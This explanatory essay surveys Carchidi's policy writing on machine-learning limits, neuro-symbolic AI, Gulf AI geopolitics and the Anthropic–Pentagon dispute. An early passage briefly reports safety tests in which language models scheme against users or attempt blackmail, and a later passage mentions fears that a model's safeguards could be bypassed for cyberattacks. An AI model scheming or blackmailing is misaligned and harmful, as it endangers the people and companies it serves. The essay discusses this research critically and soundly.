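The implications of Carchidi's argument for artificial general intelligence (AGI) depend on how AGI is defined. If AGI means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, his argument sets no limit on it, because a system could do all of that work on request. If AGI means a mind that decides for itself what to think and talk about, better responses to prompts won't produce one. Carchidi doubts that computation alone could produce such a mind, but calls the future an open question. His policy articles make separate claims about the limits of machine learning, which need their own evidence.

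Carchidi sees no barrier to language models having widespread social, economic and cultural effects, and says that they can be so useful "precisely because" they behave mechanically. For example, a model doesn't need free will to replace a company's translators.

The argument also does little to show that language models are safe. Researchers have tested whether models will scheme against their users or resort to blackmail. Carchidi objects when they call models that do so "misaligned", because the word suggests intentions, and prefers to say that they are malfunctioning. He thinks the test environment determines their behaviour. But a model that attempts blackmail in a test might also attempt it in a company under similar conditions, and its lack of choice would not make the victim any safer.

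## What does Carchidi write about AI in defence and geopolitics?

In most of his policy writing, Carchidi warns governments against relying entirely on one kind of AI. He has argued since 2022 that machine learning, the method behind all language models, has limits that more data and computing power won't remove. He wants the United States to fund research on alternatives. He also writes about the Gulf states' place in the rivalry between the United States and China and, for Forecast International, about the companies that supply AI to the Pentagon.

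Between August 2022 and April 2026, Carchidi published at least 25 articles and reports for policy readers in 12 outlets. Seven appeared in the *National Interest* and five at the Middle East Institute. He has also written for the Washington newspaper *The Hill*, the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the New Lines Institute, the *Cairo Review of Global Affairs*, the Singapore magazine ThinkChina and the policy journal *American Affairs*.

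### From an AI winter to "algorithmic stagnation"

In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Carchidi published *What if Machine Learning Is Less Than It Seems?* in the *National Interest*. In it, he raised the possibility of an "AI winter", a period in which inflated hopes for AI collapse and private funding dries up. He didn't predict one, but he thought the Pentagon should prepare for it because private companies did most American AI research. He recommended that the Pentagon reward companies working on other approaches and consult psychologists, neuroscientists and anthropologists on how to test AI. He also wanted the government to spend more on basic research.

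An AI winter hasn't come. In *Are We Due for an AI Winter?* (2023), Carchidi acknowledged that the best systems' abilities had "dramatically changed". Funding also grew, and in February 2026 he noted in *Anthropic and the U.S. DoD*, a post for Forecast International, that the AI company Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

By 2024 he was more worried that the United States would commit to the wrong technology. In *The Risk to America's AI Dominance Is Algorithmic Stagnation*, an article for Geopolitical Monitor, he used a division of AI into three waves from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Programmers wrote human knowledge into first-wave systems as explicit rules, an approach called symbolic AI. Second-wave systems learn from data. Third-wave systems would adapt to new situations, and Carchidi's favoured candidate is neuro-symbolic AI, which combines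 learning with explicit rules.

He pointed out that researchers in other countries were already looking past the second wave. The state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has worked since 2020 on systems that need little data. The computer scientist Amit Sheth told Indian officials that their country could "dominate" the third phase. Carchidi feared that American export controls on advanced chips would protect the US lead only while the best AI needed enormous computing power.

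He saw the same assumption in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to report on certain models if training them took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" that most Claude models released that year fell below this figure, including some that advanced the frontier. This partly supports Carchidi, because it shows that computing power alone is a poor guide to what a model can do. But Kaplan attributes most of the recent progress to better algorithms, so machine learning hasn't stagnated in the way Carchidi feared.

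### The case for a new paradigm

Carchidi made the argument at length in *American AI Leadership Should Not Be Defined By Machine Learning*, a May 2025 report for the New Lines Institute. He calls machine learning "fundamentally limited" and compares the enthusiasm for it to that of 1983, when many people expected symbolic AI to produce general machine intelligence and DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative. The programme made progress on specific problems, such as speech recognition, but had disappeared by 1993.

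A congressional commission had recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Carchidi instead proposed a national institute for neuro-symbolic research. It would receive about $20 million over five years and would not aim to build AGI. He also supported export controls as a way to gain time, provided they were targeted and in proportion to what the AI could do.

Some of his best evidence comes from a group at Arizona State University that tests whether language models can plan. In its Blocksworld test, a model has to find a series of moves that stacks blocks in the required order. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, solved 97.8%, but its score fell to 52.8% and 37.3% on two altered versions. On problems that needed at least 20 moves, it solved 23.63%. Fast Downward, a symbolic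 planning program that is much cheaper to run, solved every problem.

Carchidi concludes that a model can improve enormously and still lack the guarantee that a simpler program provides. That's true, but the planner Fast Downward works only after someone has described the problem in a formal language. A language model could write that description and then run the planner, which would be close to the hybrid he favours.

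His assessment of another test, ARC-AGI, has held up less well. The test uses abstract puzzles to measure how well a system adapts to new problems. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024, but Carchidi doubted that the result pointed towards a solution to machine learning's deeper problems. The model had used a lot of computing power and had trained on the test's public examples. At first the evidence supported his view. François Chollet and colleagues reported in "ARC-AGI-2" (May 2025) that o3 scored only 3% on a harder version of the test.

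But by November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on that harder version, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". On the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, the model scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Carchidi was wrong to expect so little from machine learning on this test, though the gap between the two setups supports his separate complaint that scores depend heavily on how a test is run.

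### Reliability where failure is dangerous

That complaint is central to *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (2026), his second report for the New Lines Institute. The report concerns safety-critical systems, whose failure could harm people or the environment. Carchidi says such a system must at least be accurate and always give the same output for the same input. He thinks general-purpose models meet neither requirement.

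He cites Su and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o's best and worst scores on a widely used knowledge test differed by 45.6% when they changed only the character separating the example questions in the prompt. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that some small models' scores on a mathematics test varied by up to 8% depending on the hardware that ran them. These results support Carchidi's point that a high score doesn't guarantee reliability. But the models were already old when he published the report in March 2026, so the results can't show how reliable the newest models are.

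Carchidi also draws on the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who uses the Pentagon's nine-level scale for how ready a technology is. She argues that generative AI went from the laboratory to the market without going through the middle levels, in which engineers test a technology under increasingly realistic conditions. Military drones, by contrast, had 30 years of sustained military research and development. Carchidi wants federal officials to consider a similar scale for autonomous commercial systems. He also asks for $1.5 billion over five years for safety-critical neuro-symbolic research, and $80 million to $100 million for a new research institute. The amount for the institute is at least four times what he had suggested ten months earlier.

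Later work in mathematics has weakened one part of Carchidi's case and strengthened another. In the report, he cites Petrov and colleagues, who found in 2025 that models' proofs contained flawed logic and unjustified assumptions. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

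Models can therefore produce far better mathematics than Carchidi's evidence suggested. But in 2025 he had recommended much the same arrangement, in which a language model proposes answers and a symbolic program checks them. This arrangement works for theorems because mathematicians can state exactly what counts as correct, which nobody can do for everything a car might meet on a street.

Carchidi's idea of neuro-symbolic AI is also so broad that it's hard to test. He counts AlphaGo and Meta's Cicero, which plays the strategy game Diplomacy, as examples. By that standard, a company that adds a rule-based checker to a language model has already moved beyond pure machine learning. Companies could therefore bring about much of the change he wants without a new federal programme.

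Symbolic AI has also been unreliable. In both reports Carchidi quotes critics of the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme that relied heavily on symbolic AI. They warned in 1984 that AI systems tend to "act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". Explicit rules can guarantee an answer only in situations their designers foresaw, so a hybrid could have the same weakness.

Carchidi's standard may also be too strict for some uses. He compares AI with cars and aircraft, whose machinery rarely fails catastrophically. Self-driving cars may be better compared with human drivers, who offer no guarantees either. He notes that several Waymo cars froze in San Francisco's streets during a power cut in December 2025, but gives no crash rates for Waymo or for human drivers.

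Carchidi also writes in the report that AI in safety-critical fields won't resemble the "heavenly or nightmarish visions" of AGI or superintelligence. He doesn't estimate the risk of a catastrophe. The danger he describes is that companies will keep testing unfinished systems on the public, and that people will die without the systems ever becoming reliable.

### The Gulf states between Washington and Beijing

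The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia want to become AI powers and have the money to try. In *The technical is geopolitical* (Middle East Institute, May 2023), Carchidi argued that the United States and the UAE should base new political, diplomatic and military cooperation on the technical development of AI.

He returned to the UAE in the 2024 article on stagnation. Microsoft had agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, after negotiations that involved the Biden administration. Carchidi saw this as tentative evidence that American policymakers understood the need to work with partners' own AI efforts, even when those partners had uncomfortably close links with China. But he didn't expect Microsoft to develop third-wave AI while it was competing over generative AI. He thought governments would have to organise that research, perhaps through partnerships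 such as AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States.

Carchidi's November 2024 report for the Middle East Institute covers how the US-China rivalry affects the UAE and Saudi Arabia. He tries to define "AI supremacy" and argues for an American strategy that fits a broader understanding of the term. By the summer of 2025 his emphasis had apparently changed. The title of his *Cairo Review* article, *Great Power Competition Makes Its Exit as Middle Eastern AI Ambitions Grow*, puts the region's own plans ahead of the contest between Washington and Beijing.

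Carchidi's work on the region is closely connected with that of Mohammed Soliman, his programme director at the Middle East Institute. Together they wrote the institute's advice on the federal AI plan, *Roadmap for America's Leadership in AI Action Plan* (2025), in which they backed more accurate, explainable and adaptable AI. They also called for a national institute for third-wave AI and for data-centre zones with advance permits in states such as Nevada and Texas. Carchidi evidently doesn't object to building infrastructure for machine learning, as long as the government also pays for alternatives.

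In April 2026 Carchidi reviewed Soliman's book *West Asia* for *American Affairs*. He begins with Soliman's complaint that much of the Middle East scholarship at Georgetown University felt outdated, sometimes by a generation or two, which led Soliman to ask where the Middle East is and who defines its boundaries. Carchidi counts the book among "thoughtful works" and relates it to the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. He knows Soliman's thinking well, but the two had collaborated before, so his praise isn't independent.

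### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million to develop AI for military and office use. By January 2026 the two were arguing over how the military could use it. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February, newspapers reported that US forces had used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

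Carchidi saw a "Frankenstein's Monster effect": AI companies had told customers that anyone who failed to adopt the technology would fall irrevocably behind, and Pentagon leaders now believed this and resisted limits on its use. He also speculated that officials had leaked the story about Maduro to pressure Anthropic, whose safety researchers would find it painful. He considers those researchers sincere, "if prone to Silicon Valley's familiar bouts of AI-driven mystical fervor".

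In *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026), Carchidi points out that two of Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's decisions about Anthropic seem incompatible. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would keep its products out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, but he also said the Pentagon would go on using them for up to six months. The announcement came after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the Pentagon's terms on 26 February and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

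Carchidi was most struck that Amodei, who was selling the technology, admitted that it was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He would have expected the Pentagon to raise this problem. He concluded that its leaders still care about reliability, which they traditionally demand, but now care more about having full access to AI. This is a reasonable reading of the dispute, though officials may have tested the models without saying so.

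The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that US commanders had used Claude during the attacks on Iran, partly to identify targets. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, also says in *The AI Balance of Power* that Claude supported the operations, and calls the supply chain designation an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic. Carchidi warned that such reports reveal little about how much the model mattered. He stressed that commanders decide how reliable a tool must be, since the technology can't set or enforce that standard. He returned to the theme in *AI in Iran: It's Not (Just) About Capabilities*, a post for Forecast International that opens with Anthony King's argument that military AI is above all about organisation.

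### The Fable suspension and cybersecurity

On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that someone could get round Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer.

In *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), Carchidi gave reasons why the order might or might not survive a legal challenge. The government had no agreed threshold for when a model was too dangerous, and ten days earlier Trump had given officials 60 days to develop one. But courts often defer to the government on national security. Carchidi also reported, without endorsing it, Amodei's recent proposal that the government should be able to block dangerous models, including on cybersecurity grounds.

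He made no firm prediction about the order. By November 2026, customers could use a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis ranked first in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index". The government was therefore no longer keeping all Fable models off the market, but this doesn't show whether the original order would have survived in court.

Carchidi recommended "some sobriety" about the suspension, which many commentators treated as a sign that language models were about to change the distribution of power. A model that helps programmers write far more code has changed how they work, but he thinks a real transformation requires someone to use that ability for a new purpose. He made an exception for cybersecurity, where he said language models were having more effect than in many other fields.

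When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, Carchidi wrote in a headline that the model "strikes fear in the hearts of cyber defenders". In an October post for Forecast International, *Cybersecurity Is a Dance, Not a Fortress*, he described the excitement about cybersecurity as "mania". The title suggests that attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other, in which case a stronger model wouldn't give either side a permanent advantage.

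### Contractors and the AI bubble

Carchidi also discussed politics in a November 2026 post on Palantir, the main contractor for the Maven Smart System, a military AI system. He placed the company at the centre of American and international "initiatives and controversies", and asked what the midterm elections might mean for it. With Carter Palmer, he wrote for Washington Technology about Golden Dome, Trump's proposed space-based missile shield. They wrote that it would rely heavily on AI to react quickly enough to hit missiles soon after launch, and called this a gamble.

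Carchidi also returned to his earlier concern about private funding. In *The AI bubble in Defense* (2025), a commentary for Nextgov, a news site about government technology, he considered who could pay for AI research if investors lost confidence. He suggested India, if it spent more on basic research, and Gulf states with large sovereign wealth funds. The US government had the money, but he doubted its willingness to do so because its support for basic science was declining. He acknowledged that AI was a partial exception, since the White House strongly backed it and the leading companies had Pentagon contracts. According to Washington Technology, he advised defence contractors to concentrate on the hardest 10% of problems.
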